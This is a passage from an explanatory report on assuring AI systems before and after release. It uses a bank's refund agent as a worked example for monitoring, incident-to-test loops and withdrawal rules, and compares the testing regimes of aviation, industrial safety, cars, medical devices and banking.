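| Human factors | Do people get good, understandable results? | Customers who give up halfway; how long reviewers spend on each request |
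| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Similar excuses from many different accounts |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Complaints that the agent failed to pass on to staff |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Reports of scammers using fake chat windows |

The survey shows what practitioners find hard, but not how common each problem is or which remedy works. Participants said they lacked standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. The bank would face several of the reported difficulties. Its evidence is scattered across chat transcripts, identity logs and payment logs, so it needs to give each conversation a single number that appears in all three. The transcripts also contain personal details, so the bank has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. A few employees can't read 50,000 conversations a month,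 but a program can check every payment against the identity log, leaving staff to read the exceptions and a random sample of the rest.

As part of monitoring, the EU code also requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access for continued testing of the released model and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

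### Comparing real use with the test

Monitoring data mean little without an expected value and a limit on how far results may depart from it. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues called these baselines and deviation thresholds. The bank's baselines come from its test record, which is another reason to count the same things in the same way before and after release.

During the first three months, the agent handles only a fifth of refund requests, about 1,000 a month. A month without an unverified payment instruction is weak evidence, because even an agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 without a failure. After three such months, the bank has 3,000 real conversations and can calculate the same upper limit as it did from the test. The new figure is more useful because it comes from conversations with real customers and probably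 some real fraudsters.

Wrongly refused refunds are harder to count. In the test, the bank knew which requests were valid, but after release somebody has to work that out. Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for monitoring are often late, expensive or unavailable. Suppose the agent refuses 230 of the first month's 1,000 requests. Staff check all 230 and find that 30 were valid. If about 800 of the 1,000 requests were valid, the agent refused nearly 4% of valid requests, three times the rate in the test and well above the 2% limit.

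If the bank had counted only complaints, it would probably have missed this. Perhaps four of the 30 customers would complain, while the others would assume that the agent was right or decide that $15 wasn't worth an argument. Four complaints among 800 valid requests would look like a failure rate of 0.5%. Surveys don't solve the problem. One workshop participant warned that people either ignore them or answer only when unhappy. Complaints are even less useful for detecting unverified payments, because a fraudster who receives $180 has no reason to complain.

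### From an incident to a new test

The EU code defines a *near miss* as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The bank can apply the idea to smaller harms. Suppose its payment service blocks an instruction in May because the agent hasn't checked the customer's identity. Nobody loses money, but the bank still has reason to act, because the agent failed in the way the bank feared and only the block prevented the payment.

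The transcript shows that the customer changed their phone number and asked for a refund in the same conversation. The agent treated the message confirming the new number as a successful identity check. The test team searches earlier conversations for the same pattern, then writes 30 test cases that combine a refund with other requests. It also investigates why 3,000 prompts didn't reveal the fault, and finds that they included no conversations about more than one subject. The bank therefore has to correct the agent and change how it selects prompts.

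The 30 cases go into the permanent test set, but the bank should report their results separately. Engineers will work on the agent until it passes them, so a perfect score shows that this fault is gone but reveals little about how often the agent fails in general.

The test team often never hears about the incident. The fraud department reimburses a customer, closes the case and files it in its own system. The help desk records another case as a "login problem". Each department has done its job, but the next version goes through the same tests as the last. The bank could prevent this by sending every suspected incident to the test team and keeping the case open until the team has written a test or recorded why none is needed.

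Samwald and colleagues point out that information about incidents is often dispersed and may have been overwritten by the time a developer learns what happened. The code therefore requires developers to track relevant information before an incident. A serious-incident report must eventually include the chain of events, a root-cause analysis, and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Developers must keep their incident records for at least five years.

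Sharing safety information can help other organisations test better, which a report to an authority may not do. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal incident reports from the continuous exchange of safety information for collective learning and prevention. The bank should tell its model supplier about the confusion over phone numbers even if no law requires it, because other customers' agents may make the same mistake. NIST has also published key practices for responding to incidents that happen before release, during training and evaluation.

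### When to withdraw a system

One participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was if monitoring detected an anomaly. The bank should decide how to respond to anomalies before launch, for the same reasons it set its acceptance criteria before the test.

Switching everything off isn't the only choice. AISI Japan starts from the assumption that incidents are inevitable, and wants organisations to be able to see what an AI system is doing and contain it. An organisation that can't tell how far a problem extends may have to suspend far more than necessary. The bank can disconnect its agent from the payment service and let it go on answering questions while staff handle refunds. Its rules might be:

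- If the agent sends one payment instruction without an identity check, staff read the transcript within a working day.
- If two such instructions have the same cause, the month's total exceeds five, or a payment gets past the block, the bank disconnects the agent from the payment service.
- If the agent shows one customer's details to another, the bank takes it offline completely.
- If the payment or identity logs stop working, the bank disconnects the agent from the payment service until they work again.

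The monthly limit should be one instead of five while the agent handles only a fifth of refund requests. Without logs, the bank cannot tell whether the agent is working properly, so the rule about them is needed even though it may seem harsh.

The bank should practise disconnecting the agent from payments before it has to, and check that staff can handle the extra refunds. Going back to an earlier version may be quicker than correcting the new one, but only if the supplier still offers the old model and that version doesn't have the same fault. Version 4.2 might also have the phone-number fault, because its test never included such conversations. The bank should restore the agent's access to payments only when a version passes the launch criteria again, on new prompts that include the kind of conversation that went wrong.

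## How aviation, industrial and automotive safety, medical devices and banking set testing requirements

The bank set its own limits, chose its own testers and wrote its own rules for retesting because the documents on AI leave most of these decisions open. Several older industries give the maker less discretion. They usually grade a component by how bad its failure would be, and this grade, called an *assurance level*, determines how much checking the maker has to do. Engineers and regulators developed these rules for conventional software, hardware and statistics, so they do not necessarily work for machine learning.

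### Aviation: levels A to E

To grade software, aircraft engineers first list the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down after landing, and work out the worst that could happen if each one failed. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the grade depends on this severity and on protection elsewhere in the design. If a separate mechanical lock would prevent the accident, the software may get a lower grade.

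Under the US rule for large aeroplanes, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single failure. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing aircraft software, puts the limit at one in a billion, which engineers count per hour of flight. By the arithmetic the bank used, to show that a system meets this limit, a maker would need to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years continuously.

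Aviation requires the maker to show that it built and checked the software as carefully as its grade demands, rather than prove a failure rate by testing. Hayhurst (2001), in a NASA tutorial on testing aircraft software, explains that the usual statistical approaches to quality work well for physical devices but not for software.

DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011, defines the care required in developing aircraft software. It sets objectives for each software level, such as having a test for every requirement, and leaves the maker to plan how to meet them.

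| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 or 33 | Every statement, every decision, and the separate effect of every condition |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 or 21 | Every statement and every decision |
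| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 or 8 | Every statement |
| D | Inconvenience, or slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 or 5 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that an objective needs independence if someone other than the person who wrote an item has to verify it. The verifier can work for the same company. The table gives two figures because published counts differ. Rapita Systems' counts are three higher than others at every level from A to D, possibly because only some counts include the three objectives on dealing with the certification authority.

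Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for twelve more. The number of objectives drops most between levels C and D, so a maker has a strong financial reason to argue that a failure would only be a nuisance.

### Tracing requirements and covering the code

Suppose an airliner has thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway. If one opened in flight, the aircraft could crash, so the software that unlocks them is level A. One requirement for that software is to keep the reversers locked in flight.

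The maker has to trace this requirement down to a more detailed one about which sensors to read, then to the lines of code that read them, the tests of those lines and the test results. Following the trace down reveals requirements that nobody has tested, and following it back up reveals code that isn't linked to any requirement. That code might be a debugging command that an engineer forgot to delete, which tests written from the requirements wouldn't run.

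Makers also find such code by measuring *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code the tests have run. At level A they need *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). A decision is a piece of logic that is either true or false, and a condition is one of the simple facts it depends on. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Say the software unlocks the reversers if the left wheels or the right wheels are on the ground. (Real systems check more than this.) Three tests are enough:

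| Test | Left wheels on the ground | Right wheels on the ground | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Unlocked |
| 2 | No | Yes | Unlocked |
| 3 | No | No | Locked |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the left wheels, and the result changes, so the left wheels matter. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for the right wheels.

Weaker measures would let mistakes through. Tests 1 and 3 alone produce both outcomes, which is enough for decision coverage at level B, but both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the right wheels. A team could instead test with all the wheels on the ground and then with none. Each condition would be true in one test and false in the other, but both tests would pass whether the code used "left or right" or "left and right". If the code wrongly used "and", an aircraft that touched down on one side first would have to wait for its reversers.

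Testing every combination of conditions would be safer still, and with two conditions it takes only one more test than MC/DC, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition. Hayhurst reports a survey of level A software from five aircraft systems in which about four-fifths of the roughly 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 independent inputs, testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second, whereas MC/DC needs a minimum of 37 tests.

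Coverage doesn't show that the requirements are right. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two people died. It overran partly because its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gear legs carried weight, and in the crosswind one leg touched down well after the other. The software did what its designers had specified, so full coverage wouldn't have revealed the problem.

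A maker also can't simply write tests to match the code until coverage reaches 100%. Hayhurst stresses that the tests must come from the requirements. An engineer who writes a test for each line of code will tend to treat whatever the code does as correct, and won't notice a requirement that nobody implemented.

### Who checks aircraft software, and what happens when it changes

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes three layers in aviation software certification. The manufacturer or supplier produces the evidence. Evaluators accredited by the aviation authority, known in the US as designated engineering representatives, examine it at four stages of development. The authority oversees the evaluators.

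The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets its rules. The FAA grants this acceptance in a circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which it lists as active. The circular is voluntary, but a maker that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. The maker sends the FAA its plan for certification, a list identifying the exact software and a summary of what it did. It must produce the rest of the evidence, including reviews and test results, if the FAA asks.

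When a maker modifies older approved software, the circular calls for a *change impact analysis* to identify what the change affects and which checks the maker has to repeat. Before reusing old software on a new aircraft, the maker also has to review the software's service history and plan how to resolve any safety problems. Holders of FAA approvals must report certain failures within 24 hours of establishing that they happened.

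### Industrial safety: failure rates per hour

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. It assigns each *safety function*, a specific job such as shutting a valve before a tank bursts, one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Level 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use | Chance of failing when needed, for functions used at most once a year |
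|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The level depends on how much the function has to reduce the risk. For example, a chemical tank might burst about once in ten years without protection. If the company decides it can tolerate one burst in 50,000 years, it has to reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000. A mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten provides a factor of ten. The electronic shut-off has to provide the remaining factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

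This calculation assumes that the two protections fail independently. If the same corrosive vapour can jam both, the true risk is much higher than the calculated risk, so the standard also requires engineers to consider common causes of failure.

Engineers can use past data to estimate how often a valve or circuit will wear out. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start and appear whenever an input triggers them, so IEC 61508 handles software much as aviation does. Its tables list techniques as recommended or highly recommended at each level, and a developer who skips a highly recommended one must justify doing so. MC/DC, for example, is highly recommended at SIL 4.

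The higher the safety integrity level (SIL), the more independent the final safety assessor must be. At SIL 1 an independent person is enough, while at SIL 4 the assessor must come from an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and 3, the required independence depends on factors such as how new the design is. The standard doesn't require government approval, but many customers ask for a certificate from a private testing body, and some safety regulators treat conformity as good practice.

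The plant owner keeps records of the hazard analysis, the tests and any later modifications. The owner also has to test the shut-off at fixed intervals, because a valve left unused for three years may have seized. If the tank turns out to need the shut-off once a year rather than once every ten years, the engineers have to redo the original calculation.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

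ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Car makers begin with a hazardous event, which combines a malfunction with a driving situation, and rate it in three ways:

- **Severity** runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that people may not survive.
- **Exposure** runs from E1, for situations most drivers meet less than once a year, to E4, for those that make up more than a tenth of driving time or occur on almost every trip.
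- **Controllability** is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

A lookup table turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The result is the same as adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Totals below 7 need only ordinary quality management.

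If a lane-keeping system suddenly steered hard to the left on a motorway, the hazard would be rated ASIL D because people could die (S3), cars spend a lot of time on motorways (E4), and few drivers would react quickly enough (C3). Designs that make a failure easier for drivers to control can receive a lower rating. If engineers weakened the steering motor until 95% of drivers could hold the wheel straight, controllability would become C2 and the level would fall to ASIL C.

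ISO 26262 also allows a lower level when the hazardous situation is rare, which DO-178C does not. A malfunction that would kill, and that no driver could control, gets only ASIL A if the situation is rare enough to be rated E1. With ten million cars on the road, a situation that each driver meets once in ten years still occurs about 2,700 times a day. The argument for the lower level is that the malfunction has to coincide with the situation, but the ratings depend on the car maker's judgements about its own product.

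The level determines how strongly the standard recommends each technique. It highly recommends MC/DC for software units at ASIL D and only recommends it at the lower levels. For ASIL D hardware, it also sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours. An assessor at this level may work for the same company as the department that did the work, but must be independent of that department in management, resources and authority over the release. The maker collects the evidence in a safety case to argue that the safety requirements are complete and that the car meets them.

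ISO 26262 is an industry standard, not a law. In the United States, car makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. A maker that finds a safety defect in cars on the road must notify the regulator within five working days, then recall the cars and fix them. The regulator can also order a recall. In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before its maker can sell it.

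### When nothing is broken

A car can crash even when every part works as designed. Its camera might fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, or its driver might trust the lane-keeping system enough to fall asleep. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases, which ISO 26262 leaves out because nothing has malfunctioned. It addresses *safety of the intended functionality*, meaning protection against harm from a design's limits or from foreseeable misuse.

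ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. For known hazards, such as low sun shining into the camera, the maker can improve the design, restrict when the system operates, and test it in those conditions. The maker also has to search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of, for instance by driving long distances on varied roads or generating unusual scenes in a simulator, until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

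Under ISO 21448, the maker sets its own acceptance criteria and decides how much testing is needed to support them, whereas ASIL D comes with a fixed list of techniques. The maker may base its criteria on a comparison with human drivers, which can require a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once in 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the American average, a maker would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Makers therefore combine road tests with simulation, whose results are reliable only to the extent that the simulator resembles real roads.

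Because makers can't find every hazard before a car is sold, the standard also requires them to monitor cars in use for hazards they missed and decide what to do about them.

### Medical devices: the software, the patient and the regulator

An insulin pump delivers doses that its software calculates. One set of rules requires the maker to show that it built the software carefully, and another requires it to show that the pump helps patients with diabetes without harming them.

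IEC 62304 covers the software. In the version amended in 2015, class A means that the software can't cause an unacceptable risk of injury, class B that it could cause a minor injury, and class C that it could cause death or serious injury. The maker may take account of protection outside the software. A separate mechanism that physically limits how much insulin the pump can deliver might move the dose calculation out of class C. (The letters run in the opposite direction from aviation's, where A is the most dangerous level.)

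For every class, IEC 62304 requires the maker to plan the work, write requirements, test the complete software against them and record known faults. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of individual units and how they fit together. Class C adds a detailed design for each unit and stricter criteria for accepting it, including how it handles faults and extreme values. The standard sets no coverage figure like aviation's and does not generally require testers to be separate from developers.

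Makers of software that makes a diagnosis or guides treatment need clinical evidence that it works, because careful programming can't show this. Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted in 2017 divides the evidence into three parts. For example, the maker of a watch that looks for irregular heartbeats would show that the rhythm is associated with disease, that the software processes the sensor's signal correctly, and that the alerts identify the right people among those who will wear the watch. The third part requires data from patients or users, though the maker can sometimes use existing records instead of running a new trial.

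The FDA also puts the whole device into one of three classes, from class I (lowest risk) to class III (highest). Makers can sell most class I devices, such as bandages, without prior review. For most class II devices, they must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, which often takes laboratory tests but no clinical trial. For class III devices, such as many life-sustaining implants, the FDA must approve the evidence of safety and effectiveness, which usually includes clinical trials. A low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market can take a separate route.

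Comparing a new device with an existing one has the same weakness as comparing each version of the bank's agent only with the previous version, because small declines can add up.

The FDA uses a stricter test than IEC 62304 to decide how much software documentation to ask for. It asks for the fuller set if a failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury without the maker's safeguards. The maker of the insulin pump would therefore have to send the fuller set even if the pump's mechanical limit had lowered its software class under IEC 62304. This prevents makers from using a safeguard to avoid having to show the FDA evidence that it works.

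After release, the maker investigates complaints and must usually tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The limit is five working days if the maker has to act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. IEC 62304 requires the maker to analyse how reported faults affect safety and to retest the software after changing it. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new FDA review.

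### Banking: the end of SR 11-7

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose in a recession. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of these models. The Federal Reserve called it SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, adopted it in 2017.

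SR 11-7 became well known for its approach to validation. It called for validators who had not developed the model, did not use it, and had no stake in whether it passed. They were supposed to assess whether the model's theory and data made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, they looked for the reason, which might be that its developers had used data only from years when jobs were easy to find. Banks were also supposed to review every model at least once a year and document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand it.

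On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a move to a more flexible, principles-based approach.

Under the new guidance, a bank grades a model by its *materiality*, which combines exposure, or how much of the bank's business depends on the model, with purpose. A model that helps decide $2 billion of mortgages has a large exposure. A model used to meet a regulatory requirement has an important purpose even if little money depends on it directly. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list it and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models need more rigorous testing, validation and monitoring.

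Validation still has the same main parts and normally comes before a model's first use. In urgent cases, a bank may start using a model earlier if it tells the people concerned about the limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on how many decisions the model can affect. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models. When a supplier keeps a model's code secret, the bank is still supposed to learn how the model works and check its results.

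The agencies also kept the idea of *effective challenge*, in which experts examine a model critically. The experts need enough knowledge to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Standing is easy to neglect, but without it the head of lending can ignore a validator's report of a serious fault.

But the agencies no longer insist on a separate validation team. They write that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable, since a careless review by another department is worth little, but it makes the requirement harder to check. An examiner can see from an organisation chart whether a validator reports to the developers' manager, but has to read the whole review to judge its rigour.

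The guidance also has little force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance, so many of them may keep their existing validation teams.

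### What American bank supervisors say about generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The guidance covers a conventional machine-learning model that flags suspicious card payments, but not the refund agent, which generates text and moves money. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for generative and agentic systems. In April they planned to ask the public for information on how banks use AI.

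The OCC has since given its examiners a more specific supervisory framework, which OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced on 4 November ("super intelligence" is the government's new name for AI). The framework, OCC (2026), has 16 components, including testing, monitoring, documentation and independent challenge, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests grading a system by the potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. By that reasoning, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The refund agent would probably get a fairly high grade, since it pays customers without a person approving each payment.

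The OCC's framework creates no requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The amount and independence of testing "may" depend on how material the use is, and monitoring may cover rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. An examiner could therefore ask the bank why it considers 3,000 test conversations enough, but couldn't point to a rule requiring that or any other number.

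State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group published questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### The industries compared

| Industry and main documents | Grading | Required tests | Independence | Outside approval | Duties after release |
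|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (DO-178C) | Levels A to E, by the severity of a failure | Tests traced to requirements, with more code coverage at higher levels and MC/DC at level A | Someone other than the author verifies certain items, with more such items at higher levels | Aviation authority, often through accredited evaluators | Report certain failures; analyse the impact of changes |
| Industrial safety (IEC 61508) | SIL 1 to 4, by the risk reduction needed | Failure-rate calculations for hardware; techniques recommended by level for software | From an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4 | Not required by the standard; private certificates are common | Test safety functions at intervals; reassess after changes |
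| Cars (ISO 26262 and ISO 21448) | ASIL A to D, by severity, exposure and controllability; no fixed levels in ISO 21448 | Techniques recommended by level; a search for hazards that occur without a fault | At ASIL D, an assessor independent of the department that did the work | Before sale in the EU; makers certify themselves in the US | Monitor cars in use; report and repair safety defects |
| Medical devices (IEC 62304 and FDA rules) | Software classes A to C and device classes I to III, by possible harm | Software tests that increase with the class; clinical evidence where the device needs it | No general rule for software testers; FDA staff review riskier devices | FDA review for most class II and III devices | Investigate complaints; report serious harm; seek review of significant changes |
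| Banking (SR 26-2) | Materiality, by exposure and purpose | Review of the model's design, comparison with real outcomes | Objective experts with enough standing to get changes made | None before use; examiners may look later | Monitor performance; adjust or rebuild models that deteriorate |

Aviation, industrial and automotive safety, medical devices and banking all expect more checking when failure would have worse consequences. They expect test results, evidence about how the developer built the product, and written records that someone else can follow. All provide for scrutiny by people other than the developers, at least where the risk is high, although a bank can use its own staff and a medical-device maker may leave this largely to the regulator. The maker or user must also keep monitoring the product after release and reconsider the evidence when something important changes.

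## Which of those requirements can be applied to AI

Requirements for how an organisation behaves can usually be applied to AI, but those that depend on knowing how the product works internally often can't. The bank can grade its refund agent by the harm it could do, have other people check it, and report its failures without knowing how the underlying model works. But it can't identify the part of the model that makes the agent check a customer's identity before paying.

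| Requirement | Does it work for AI? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Grade by the consequences of failure | Yes | The grade applies to one use of a model, not to the model itself |
| Independent checking | Yes | The checkers need skill in AI and enough access to the model |
| Traceable records | Yes | Records also cover training data, model versions and instructions |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Reports should also reach the model's developer |
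| Review of significant changes | With changes | Regulators can approve a range of updates in advance |
| Tracing each requirement to code | Only in part | The trace stops at the data and the tests |
| Code coverage | Not for the model | Testers cover operating conditions instead |
| Proof of a very low failure rate by testing | No, and not for ordinary software either | Engineers limit what the AI can do |

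### Grading, independence, records and incident reports

A developer can't give a general-purpose model a single grade, because one customer may use it to correct spelling and another, such as a bank, to send money. The bank therefore has to grade its own use. Aircraft makers will do the same under SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for machine learning in aviation. They still have to work out what would happen if a function failed, and they can't use the standard if the consequences would be severe enough.

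Car makers may lower a grade when the dangerous situation is rare. This is risky for an AI that strangers can talk to, because a fraudster who finds a rare phrase that works can keep repeating it, whereas icy bends don't become more common when a car handles them badly.

Independent checking and traceable records need few changes beyond those the bank has already made. Incident reporting may be even more useful for AI than for machinery, because thousands of companies can build on the same model and only its developer knows who they all are.

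### Why coverage and tracing fail for a trained model

The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, repeating the same steps for each word. Typing "hello" runs almost every line, so a single test gives nearly full statement coverage without checking how the model handles a refund. MC/DC, aviation's strictest measure of coverage, is just as uninformative, because the program contains few engineer-written decisions, such as unlocking the thrust reversers if either set of wheels is on the ground. The model's learned behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted.

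Researchers have proposed counting how many of a network's artificial neurons the tests activate. Testers can do this, but nobody wrote a requirement for any particular neuron, so a high count doesn't show that the model meets its requirements.

Tracing fails for a similar reason. Suppose an aircraft maker trains a model to find the runway in camera images. In a conventional program, an engineer could trace the requirement "ignore taxiways" to the lines of code that compare widths and markings, but the trained model has no such lines. One reason SAE International and EUROCAE give for writing a new standard is that people can't directly understand the design a machine develops or trace its details to what the aircraft needs. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told other authorities that a trained model's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements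 down.

Aircraft engineers trace code back to requirements to find functions that nobody asked for, but this also fails for AI. The runway model might have learned to treat any long strip between two rows of white lights as a runway, including a motorway. Engineers can test for this if they think of it, but they have no way to search the weights exhaustively for behaviours they haven't thought of.

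### Checking the data and the operating conditions instead

The usual substitute is to trace requirements to data. For example, the requirement "find the runway in rain" becomes a requirement for correctly labelled pictures of wet runways, some for training and others for testing. A reviewer can check where the pictures came from, who labelled them and whether they resemble the airports the aircraft will use. EASA expects controls on how developers collect, select and label data, because a model's behaviour depends on the data and the learning process. EASA's MLEAP research project studied how to judge whether data are complete and representative, and whether a model works on new or disturbed inputs.

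Testers can measure how much of the range of operating conditions their tests cover, instead of how much of the code. The maker of a model that finds runways in pictures might divide the conditions into five kinds of light, six kinds of weather, four runway surfaces and ten distances, which gives 1,200 combinations. If the model finds the runway in 300 independent pictures of one combination without an error, its error rate there is probably below 1%. Doing this for every combination takes 360,000 pictures. The maker would have to seek many of them out, because ordinary flights produce few pictures of a snowy runway at dusk.

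This method covers only the conditions somebody listed. If nobody thought of a flooded field that reflects the runway lights, the maker could cover all 1,200 combinations and still miss the danger. Conventional software has the same weakness when its requirements are wrong, as the Warsaw accident showed. Engineers can at least describe a runway approach with a fairly short list of physical conditions. The bank can list languages, types of refund and states of the identity service, but it can't list everything a customer might write.

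### Three billion hours without a failure

Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete them. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the maker changes the software.

The limit is less excessive than it looks. Even at that limit, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the chance of at least one such failure at about 10% for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has several systems whose failure could destroy it.

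Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made a similar argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated an expected test time of about 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies of the system running at once. Their figure is higher than 340,000 years because they started from a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a whole ten-hour flight. They also calculated the average wait for a single failure, not the length of a failure-free run.

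Butler and Finelli then examined the obvious short cuts:

- **Testing faster than real time.** This can work for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't do much to speed that up.
- **Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement.** Each fault tends to be rarer than the last, so it takes longer to appear. For one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 faults had to go, and the last of them alone would take about 340,000 years to show itself. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)
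- **Letting several versions vote.** If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

The voting result suggests that one language model may be an unreliable check on another. If both learned from much the same text, they may well make the same mistakes.

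Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion from a different theory of probability. On their account, an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again. Justifying even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free operation. An observer who already strongly believes the system is reliable needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. Someone who concludes after 1,000 hours that a system has an even chance of lasting a million must essentially have believed it before the test began.

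### What driverless cars have shown since

Fatal car crashes are much more common than the failures people worry about in aviation, but they are still too rare for a test programme to measure. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving round the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

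Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average drivers would have had over the same distance. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the insurance-industry institute IIHS also reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

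This is strong evidence about injuries, but Waymo gathered it from trips with paying passengers on public roads, so it couldn't have supported the original decision to launch. The 271.3 million miles also don't settle the question about deaths, because Waymo's measure combines deaths with serious injuries. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drove only on city roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's defence of the RAND conclusion, which assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, whereas Waymo keeps releasing new software and entering new cities.

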